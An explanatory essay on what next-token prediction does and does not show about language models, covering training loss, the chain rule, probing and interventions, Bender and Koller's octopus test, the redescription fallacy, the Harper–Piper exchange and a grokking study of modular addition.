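# What next-token prediction does and does not show about the abilities of language models

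## How language models are trained, and what the argument infers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers begin training by feeding the network a vast quantity of existing text and adjusting the weights so that it gives a high probability to whatever comes next. This task is called next-token prediction. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces it to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951.

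Many people infer that a language model cannot plan what it will write, model the world that words describe or have goals, because it is trained only to predict the next word. The blogger Boris the Brave complains in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* of repeatedly hearing versions of this argument. Researchers disagree about it. Some hold that the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve, sets the limits of what a model can do. Others answer that the objective doesn't determine what a model learns in order to meet it. An intermediate position is that the objective makes some abilities hard to acquire but not impossible.

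### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness". A common tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the word into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network receives only the numbers, which explains some odd failures. For example, models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the word may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no separate letters to count. They liken the failure to a limit of perception.

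For any sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the model might give most of the probability to "be" and a very small amount to each of many thousands of other tokens. To compute these probabilities, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer, based on the surrounding tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. These changing lists are the model's internal activity.

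Training needs a score for each prediction. The usual score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(true next token | earlier tokens)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, using natural logarithms. Take the three-token sentence "The cat sat", with invented probabilities:

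| Text so far | True next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The cat | sat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The losses add up to 6.91. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, and the negative logarithm of 0.001 is also 6.91, so lowering the total loss on a text is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. If the model then gives "sat" a probability of 0.40, the loss on that word falls to 0.92, the total falls to 6.21, and the whole sentence becomes twice as probable. Boris the Brave puts the number of repetitions in the tens of trillions.

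The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the true token. Two networks that each give "sat" a probability of 0.40 therefore both get a loss of 0.92, even if one has memorised the sentence and the other has learned something about cats.

The word "next" is also a little misleading, because the internal activity at "The" feeds into the prediction of "sat" as well as "cat". An adjustment that lowers the loss on "sat" can therefore change the computation at "The", two tokens earlier. Boris the Brave concludes that training shapes the calculations at each token to be useful for all the tokens after it, not just the next one.

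### Two processes with one name

People use "next-token prediction" to mean both how a model is trained and how it generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that much of the debate goes wrong because people conflate the two.

In training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens as input, not its own predictions. This method is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text begins "The cat", and after "The" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 and "cat" only 0.05. The loss is high, but the model still predicts the next token from "The cat". Teacher forcing lets the network process every position in a document at once.

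When the model writes, there is no true text to follow. It receives a prompt and returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate rule then picks a token. It may take the most probable one (greedy selection) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, a process called autoregressive generation. If the draw produces "dog", everything afterwards has to continue "The dog". *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses *y* for the true earlier tokens, which the model predicts from in training, and *ŷ* for the model's own earlier tokens, which it predicts from in use.

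Objections to next-token prediction usually concern either how models generate text or how they are trained with teacher forcing. The worry that small errors compound over a long answer is about generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained with teacher forcing can fail to learn certain path-finding problems.

Models in use have also had post-training, in which developers take the base model that pretraining produced and train it further on chosen examples and on rewards for whole answers or completed tasks. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that pretraining set, so they alter the model itself rather than just adding a filter on top.

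### What the chain rule settles

One version of the argument can be dealt with by elementary probability. It holds that a system which emits one token at a time, each from a distribution over the next, could never produce text that took planning. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of any sequence equals a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

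The rule holds for every distribution over sequences, whatever process produced them. Suppose a language has only three texts. "The cat sat" occurs 50 per cent of the time, "The dog barked" 30 per cent and "A bird sang" 20 per cent. A perfect next-token predictor gives "The" a probability of 0.8 at the start. After "The", it gives "cat" 0.625 and "dog" 0.375, and after either of those the last word is certain. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives 0.5, the probability of "The cat sat". Drawing tokens one at a time from this predictor therefore produces each text with its original probability.

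The same construction works if the texts are chess games, proofs or detective novels, so the output format alone does not rule out any text. The right probability for an early token depends on what can come later. In the example, the 0.8 for "The" is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete sentences that begin with it.

The rule implies only that a suitable predictor exists, not that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the predictor must be expressive enough, with sufficient context, memory and computation. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory sets provable limits on what the transformer, the standard design of language models, can compute under various constraints. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right order is also a choice, since the same distribution has other factorisations, and that an order that is easy to write down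 may be hard to learn from.

### How researchers look inside

Researchers cannot tell from the loss or the output format how a model arrives at its probabilities, so they have to examine the trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Two methods recur in the evidence on planning and world models.

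A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that separated true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, using activity in the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks of an older design to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

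An intervention changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes in three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and holds three internal values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. Its output is copied from the second value alone. A probe reads *i* + *j* perfectly, yet overwriting that value doesn't change the output. In real language models, researchers have erased the information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and the models then got worse at choosing between "is" and "are". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that if a model relies on an encoding, removing it should harm performance. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence of use than a probe, which is why the field moved towards interventions,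 as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

The difference matters especially for planning. A probe may read a coming rhyme from the model's activity at a line break, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that the information may be present there without any later computation using it. Experiments that edit the activity can also mislead, because a crude edit damages more than its target. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to repeat the experiment with an edit of the same size in a random direction and compare the effects.

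### The argument, premise by premise

People rarely state the argument in full. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Pretraining adjusts a language model to improve one quantity, the probability that it gives to the token that comes next.
2. In use, a language model produces one thing, a probability distribution over the next token.
3. A system with this training objective and this form of output computes nothing inside except which tokens tend to follow which.
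4. A system with this training objective and this form of output aims at nothing except a likely next token.

Three conclusions follow:

- It cannot plan, because choosing a word now for the sake of a later word would take a computation that premise 3 excludes.
- It cannot have a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of what the text is about, for the same reason.
- It cannot have goals, because premise 4 leaves nothing for it to pursue beyond the next token.

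Premises 1 and 2 are engineering facts. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which people usually introduce with the word "just" or "only". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) records the current wording of the objection, that producing plausible continuations "is the only thing the model is doing".

Each conclusion has supporters, though not all of them reach it by this argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan report a growing belief that a next-token predictor is merely an "improv artist", fluent from moment to moment but without a plan. Bender and colleagues (2021), who popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots", denied that a model's text rests on "any model of the world". They reasoned that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, which is a point about the data more than the objective. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*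 (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) accordingly separates the parrot charge, which concerns meaning, from the claim that prediction is all a model does. The paper adds that if everyone accepted the second claim, it would be hard to see why such systems could pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame them for biased output.

The argument has a stronger and a weaker version, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call exclusion and superfluity. In the exclusion version, the way a model was trained rules out an ability such as reasoning. In the superfluity version, next-token prediction already explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. This weaker version supports the conclusion that we have no reason to think the model can reason, but it doesn't show that the model cannot.

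The argument also has to show that the two explanations compete, and often they do not. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a model could predict the next token by adding. Where the explanations do compete, "it predicts the next token" is a poor one because it fits any output and does not help predict which tasks a model will manage.

### Four meanings of "next-token predictor"

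Premises 3 and 4 look harmless because the phrase "next-token predictor" covers four different claims.

Next-token prediction can describe how a model was trained. That description is accurate for every base model, but it covers only part of the training of a model that has been through post-training.

Next-token prediction can describe the form of a model's output. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines a language model in the strict sense as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. This definition is correct, but little follows from it about what the function can do. Even the model's effects are not limited to text, because the surrounding program may treat some tokens as commands. Lin cites an early case, GeneGPT, in which a language model queried genetics databases while still predicting tokens. It scored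 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The phrase can also be a claim about mechanism, the computation that the trained network carries out. The claim is then that the network holds statistics of which tokens follow which but nothing richer, such as a position on a chessboard or a rhyme chosen in advance. Probes and interventions can provide direct evidence about this.

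Last, the phrase can be a claim about what the model aims at. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that a model's internal states are there to help it match the training data, so they are correct to the extent that they do that, whether or not they are true of the world. This standard of correctness comes from what the model is "supposed to do", in other words from its training. On this argument the states are not beliefs, even if the model has learned a world model, since the most efficient world model for matching the data might be simple and wrong. So a person can accept that the mechanism is rich and still deny that it aims at truth, or at anything else that people aim at.

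When these meanings are kept separate, the argument moves from claims about training and the form of the output (premises 1 and 2) to claims about mechanism and aim (premises 3 and 4). Because the premises share a phrase, this step looks like repetition. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy. It wrongly treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does, and it leaves out post-training.

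Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the first can answer a question about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, and next-token prediction alone does not explain this difference. The three authors also ask why someone who says that a language model "just" predicts tokens should not go further and say that it just multiplies numbers. It does multiply numbers, but nobody concludes from this that it does not handle words.

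Shanahan wrote that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and readers took him to mean that models cannot have beliefs. He now says that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to". The change distinguishes the form of an output from the mechanism that produces it.

The conclusions could still be true despite the faulty step. Millière and Buckner themselves think it plausible that the objective and the data constrain what a model can learn and represent. But defending the conclusions requires an independent reason to believe premise 3 or premise 4, and several critics of language models have offered one.

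## The case that a predictor can only predict

The best-known of these reasons concerns a model's training data. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and *To Dissect an Octopus* notes that the paper won an award at ACL 2020, a leading computational linguistics conference. Among other critics, Yann LeCun points to errors that compound as a model writes, Subbarao Kambhampati to the constant time a model spends on each token, and Richard Sutton to the lack of a real goal.

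### The octopus test

Bender and Koller begin with definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

*E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting a window opened. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. This meaning too has to connect to something other than words, for example by being true or false of the world.

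In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, he can predict how B will reply to A, and he notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and replies to A himself, pretending to be B.

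At first, O escapes detection because A and B are used to exchanging small talk. Such messages are mainly social, so O's replies only need to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he cannot build the device. But he may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A might well accept it. Bender and Koller say that this is because A supplies all of the reply's meaning.

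Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O would fail to pass for B here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real objects and reasoning about what they can do.

Bender and Koller conclude that text alone doesn't contain enough signal to learn either communicative intents or conventional meanings. More text would not help, since O, the octopus in their thought experiment, can listen for as long as he likes. But they think models such as BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, learn a partial and useful reflection of meaning.

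Bender and Koller count any system trained only to predict strings as a language model, whether or not it works in sequence. Their conclusion therefore has little to do with predicting the *next* word. It applies to a network that fills gaps in the middle of sentences, but not to a next-token predictor trained on sentences paired with photographs. Their argument supports premise 3 of the general argument only for models that learn from text alone, and only where the missing ability depends on meaning.

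Bender and Koller give two simpler examples of the same point. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is given a large amount of English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then asked how many dogs in a particular picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair. They think the unfairness is instructive because the tasks are impossible without a link between the text and what it is about.

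Another argument for this view is based on how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and in one experiment infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard a live speaker but not when they heard television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about language models, which learn by a different process and from far more words than any child hears.

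### Replies to the octopus

Bender and Koller answer several objections, and one of their answers makes a large concession. The code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output another program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could "conceivably" get the meaning of Java from these tests, but add that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Whether a network needs that help is an empirical question. The concession also matters beyond Java, because ordinary text is full of questions with their answers and instructions with their results, which makes it hard to say where pure form ends and partial evidence about the world begins.

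Another objection is that with enough text O could keep producing sensible replies without learning meaning. Bender and Koller answer that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O might instead work out general rules for how ropes, coconuts and catapults behave in relation to one another, and use them to answer messages he has never seen. Those rules would be a kind of world model, even if O couldn't recognise a coconut.

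Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. They then asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". But OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020 and also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few worked examples.

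The best-known published reply disputes the definition of meaning. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. The word "Thursday", for example, has no object to point at. Someone understands it by knowing that Thursday comes after Wednesday and lasts a day, and that a meeting on Thursday is not on Friday. If meaning works like this, a model could learn much of it from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that finding out whether a model has done so requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its architecture, training data and objective can't settle the question.

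Bender and Koller would not accept this account, because they think meaning must connect language to something outside it. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that much of the debate will depend on whether distributional semantics, which explains a word's meaning by the contexts it occurs in, is a viable theory of meaning. Readers can leave that question open when asking whether models can plan.

Part of the octopus argument still holds despite the reply. Knowing how "coconut" relates to other words wouldn't let O pick out a coconut from a row of objects he has never seen. A sensible-looking answer also doesn't prove understanding, since the reader may be supplying the sense. But Bender and Koller accept that photographs or records of interaction could teach a model some meaning, and they exempt systems that are trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension. Many current models have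 learned from images and have had extensive post-training, so the argument does not apply directly to them.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data, using information about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning" ("stochastic" means involving chance). Much of the paper is about the costs of ever larger models and the biases in their data. They used the parrot comparison to explain a further danger, that people will take fluent text to be the work of someone who means it.

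Bender still held this view in 2025. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) write that people read a language model's text as they read any text, by imagining a mind behind it, "but there is no mind there" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*). Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, which presents points from the book, adds that because people use language in almost everything they do, a machine that imitates language can seem close to providing medical diagnoses or personal tutoring.

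This is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence of a mind, but it isn't evidence that there is no mind, because readers would imagine one behind the text in either case. It therefore supports only the weaker, superfluity version of the argument. The stronger version needs a separate reason, and Bender's is still the one in the octopus test.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that a mechanism that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning. The charge that language models are parrots also concerns meaning, not planning. A chess program searches many moves ahead without understanding any language, so even proving that language models grasp no meaning would not show that they cannot plan.

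### Shanahan's careful version

Murray Shanahan makes a more limited claim in *Talking about Large Language Models*. Suppose someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the bare model has really answered a question about which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the text it learned from. Knowing that a name is likely to follow a phrase is not the same as knowing who first walked on the Moon.

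Shanahan thinks that words such as "believes" and "knows" require more than next-token prediction. A person who believes there is milk in the fridge can look, find none and change their mind. The bare model can't check what it writes against the world in this way. Shanahan distinguishes the model from the larger system around it, which may include a memory, a search engine or a camera, and he allows that some of these words could be more appropriate for richer systems.

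Shanahan doesn't infer from this that the bare model is bad at reasoning. In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he calls it noteworthy that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". His version of the argument is therefore much more about how people should describe a model than about what the model can do. It gives no reason to deny that a model prepares a rhyme several words in advance, though he might object to saying that the model "wants" to rhyme.

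### The argument from the simpler explanation

These critics' points suggest a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any theory of meaning or belief:

1. Training keeps only what lowers the loss.
2. Surface statistics, meaning information about which tokens tend to occur together, lower the loss a great deal.
3. Surface statistics are enough to explain what language models do.
4. If a simpler explanation is enough, there is no reason to suppose anything more complicated.

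It follows that people should not credit a model with plans or a world model until the statistical explanation fails.

Premise 2 is easy to illustrate. Suppose that "United" is followed by "States" 60 per cent of the time, "Kingdom" 30 per cent and "Airlines" 10 per cent. A network that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on the next word. A network that has learned only these three percentages has an average loss of

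0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

Simple counting has removed more than 90% of the loss. Using the fact that "London" or "airport" appeared earlier would remove some of the rest, but this is still information about which words occur together.

Premise 1 is only roughly true, since the networks that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained carried information about tense that was useless for the task. Premise 3 is the empirical one, and most of the argument's force depends on it.

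Some older experiments support this view. Niven and Kao (2019), cited by Bender and Koller, studied BERT's surprisingly good score on a test of reasoning about arguments. When they added examples that negated one part of the originals, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, the score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT often judged whether one sentence follows from another by how much their wording overlapped. This shortcut fails on a pair like "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", and BERT did worse than chance on examples designed to defeat it.

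The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, which mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average, though size doesn't affect the count. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered to include irrelevant details like this one than on the originals. The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

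These results show that models sometimes rely on shortcuts, but not that they always do. A student who falls for a trick question may still know how to multiply. To fully support premise 3, one would also have to show that surface statistics explain the successes, including those on the unseen reasoning problems that Shanahan mentions. Calling anything a model learns from text "statistics" would protect the premise, but the term would then include a working model of a chessboard, and the premise would no longer be a reason to doubt that a language model has one.

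It is also not obvious which explanation is simpler. A network could in principle learn to add two numbers from 0 to 999 by memorising a table of a million entries. The general method taught in schools needs only 200 cases, which are the sums of each pair of digits with and without a carry.

In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2026) makes a related argument about the burden of proof. He says that no video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri, however realistic, could convince him unless he had already seen good evidence of people reaching Mars and the outer planets, because faking the video is far easier than making the journey. He thinks it is likewise far easier to produce a plausible conversation than a conscious speaker, and he would first want to see artificial agents that survive as well as a lizard and deal with novelty as well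 as a mouse. This standard is reasonable when the conversation is the only evidence for a claim. The argument has less force against claims about planning or world models, because researchers can look inside the network.

Adrian de Wynter suggests a different default, in which experimenters begin by assuming that language models are not unique in whatever they show, rather than that they have human-like attributes. In his paper, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), he builds and trains a small neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*. He also argues that assuming in general that a system has human-like attributes, or that it lacks them, leads to circular or uninformative conclusions, and he asks instead for explicit criteria of measurement. On this view, experimenters can start from the simpler explanation, but they can't count it as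 a finding.

### Harper, Piper and the public argument

In the press, the argument usually appears without these qualifications. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to follow another. In the extract quoted on Slashdot, he also says they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The simpler explanation could support "do not", but "cannot" and "will not" require an argument that rules understanding out, and the extract gives only the account of guessing words. A reader's comment on Slashdot also quotes Harper as saying that calling AI a con does not mean denying that it is remarkable or might transform the world.

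Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Her main objection is that Harper describes the first stage of training as if it were the only one. To show the difference later training makes, she ran the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned and was elected to Congress in 1887. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about a Mrs Taylor and some old documents. A model that has had post-training treats the same words as an instruction and tries to write the poem.

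Piper claims that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from work done after pretraining. The demonstration shows that post-training changes how a model behaves, but not how much of the model's ability comes from post-training, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than Claude or ChatGPT, as she partly acknowledges. To support her claim, she would need to compare a large base model with the same model after post-training.

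Piper also argues that a chatbot cannot be limited to the most likely next token, since it will write surprising text if asked to. This is less of a problem for Harper than it seems, because an odd word becomes a likely continuation once the prompt asks for something surprising. The example does show that "likely" can mean likely as a response to an instruction, rather than common in ordinary text.

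Her other argument is based on what current models can do. She asked Claude to find and install a base model on her computer, and it did so within five minutes while also helping her modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot, read the error message and fixed the fault. This is hard to reconcile with Harper's claim that such systems are not smart in any recognisably human sense. But it doesn't show what computation Claude used, and someone who accepts premise 3 could reply that surface statistics are enough for more tasks than anyone expected.

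A reader commenting on Piper's article defended Harper, saying that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage and that post-training only shifts the distribution of its predictions. This is true of the form of the output, but Piper is talking about how the model was trained and what it does in use, so both can be right. Grzankowski and colleagues offer a comparison that supports Piper. They think language models are like Play-Doh, which was sold as a wallpaper cleaner until children began playing with it and the manufacturer changed it to make a better toy. Developers similarly retrain language models to answer questions and give advice. By contrast, they consider WD-40, which was designed to displace water, still basically a water displacer because the company has not reworked it for the people who use it as a lubricant.

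Chiang describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains the model to be consistent with a long document about its values. He thinks the result of this post-training is still a "sentence-continuation machine", only one more likely to produce the sentences of a thoughtful, moral person. But he denies that Claude can reason morally because he thinks moral reasoning depends on emotions and a lifetime of experience. He treats it as different in kind from the reasoning needed for tasks such as writing code, so someone could accept all of this and still think that Claude plans its code.

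Lisikh goes further in *The AI reasoning myth*. He says that the "core trick" of word prediction never changes as models grow, and that the models cannot deduce anything because their architecture "doesn't implement logical inference". Nobody programs rules of logic into a language model, but nobody programs in rules of grammar either, and the model still learns to write grammatical sentences from the text.

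## The case that the objective does not settle what is learned

The reply to Lisikh applies to many similar arguments. A simple description of how a system works, even a true one, doesn't by itself show what the system cannot do. Several philosophers and the blogger Scott Alexander have made this point about language models. Other writers go further, claiming that a system can predict text well only if it understands what the text is about.

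### The redescription fallacy

The redescription fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some ability because a simpler description also fits it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) find it in claims that a model merely predicts the next token, performs statistical calculations or does linear algebra. They compare it to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. These descriptions of the piano and the brain are accurate, but the conclusions don't follow from them.

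The argument is missing the premise that nothing fitting the low-level description could have the capacity. Millière and Buckner accept that the argument becomes valid if the critic can show this. This is easy to show for some predictors, such as a program that predicts each word from the previous word alone. After "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", the program uses only "cabinet", so it must give "is" the same probability both times. It therefore cannot reliably make the verb agree with its subject, and anyone can prove this without running it. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that a language model that worked this way might deserve to be called a mere next-token predictor. But a transformer can use every earlier word in its context, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

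Bender and Koller avoid the fallacy in their octopus argument because they give a separate reason, about the training data, for thinking that a text predictor cannot learn meaning.

Millière and Buckner think that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle what it can do, so they also want evidence about its behaviour and internal workings. They explain why behaviour alone is not enough either with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an adult's, but it would only be looking up answers, and most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent.

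Blockhead is a serious possibility for neural networks. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised random labels for huge numbers of examples, where there was no rule to discover. They suggest starting from the hypothesis that a model is only a Blockhead and looking for evidence against it. They think language models can repeat long stretches of their training text but can also combine patterns from it into something new.

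### Genes, tokens and levels

Grzankowski and colleagues compare the phrase "just a next-token predictor" to a once prominent view in biology. George Williams and Richard Dawkins explained evolution from the "gene's-eye view", on which natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that this view is incomplete. For example, some stretches of DNA make extra copies of themselves within a genome. Selection between genes favours these stretches, but selection between whole genomes works against them if the copies disrupt the genome. Biologists have to follow both kinds of selection to understand what happens.

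The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so affect which replicators survive. A gene is a replicator and an organism is an interactor. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to replicators and sentences to interactors. Next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a sentence, but not why the sentence is a sensible answer to a question. To explain that, we have to describe what the model has learned about how tokens relate to each other across whole sentences and paragraphs.

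They also see a formal connection between reinforcement learning and the way a successful type spreads through a population. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner tries a response at random and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, much as a successful type becomes more common. This connection fits post-training better than pretraining, because the model doesn't try out responses in pretraining.

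The comparison is a good reason to want explanations at more than one level, but it weakens premise 3 less than it may seem to. Grzankowski and colleagues describe what the model learns as an "association network" among tokens, which includes grammar and possibly meaning. Someone who believes a model holds only information about which tokens go together could accept most of that description.

Alexander uses biology for a different purpose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which he wrote in February 2026 in response to the comments on Piper's article, he argues that the phrase mixes up the process that shaped a system with the processes inside it. He separates several levels and finds a human counterpart for each:

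| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What made the learner | Evolution, which favours reproduction | A company, which wants a profitable product |
| How the learner learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it has learned | Facts about tigers, the steps of arithmetic | Probably a world model and similar steps |
| How that is physically encoded | Patterns among neurons | Geometric patterns in internal activity |

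The second row relies on predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Alexander says that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about predicting anything. Nor is the adult thinking about reproduction, although evolution shaped the brain by selecting for it, and a monk can use that same brain to take a vow of celibacy.

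Alexander's best evidence is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks. When a document has lines of roughly equal length, a model must predict where each line will break, because a line break is a token like any other. In Alexander's account, which he admits is rough, Claude keeps track of how many characters it has used on the current line. A separate feature for each possible count would take up too much room, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with other lengths by rotating such curves.

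This is literally next-token prediction, and the mechanism involves counting and comparing. Claude receives tokens rather than characters, so it must also have learned something about how long the tokens are. This is still one narrow skill, and the study doesn't show how Claude does anything else.

### A network that learned to add

Researchers have worked out the mechanism much more completely in a network small enough to analyze in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

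The network receives three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives a probability to each of the 113 possible answers. The loss is the same as for a language model, except that it is computed only on the answer. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the others for testing.

At least two very different mechanisms fit the training pairs. A network could store the 3,830 answers in a lookup table, or it could use a method that works for any pair:

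| Mechanism | Loss on the training pairs | Loss on the unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that guesses evenly elsewhere | 0 | 4.73 |
| General method of addition | 0 | 0 |

The training program only measures the loss on the training pairs, so it cannot tell these mechanisms apart.

The network first memorised the training pairs, soon getting every one right while doing badly on unseen pairs. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such sudden improvement, long after a network has mastered its training data, is called grokking. The test results rule out a pure lookup table but don't show what method the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and internal activity.

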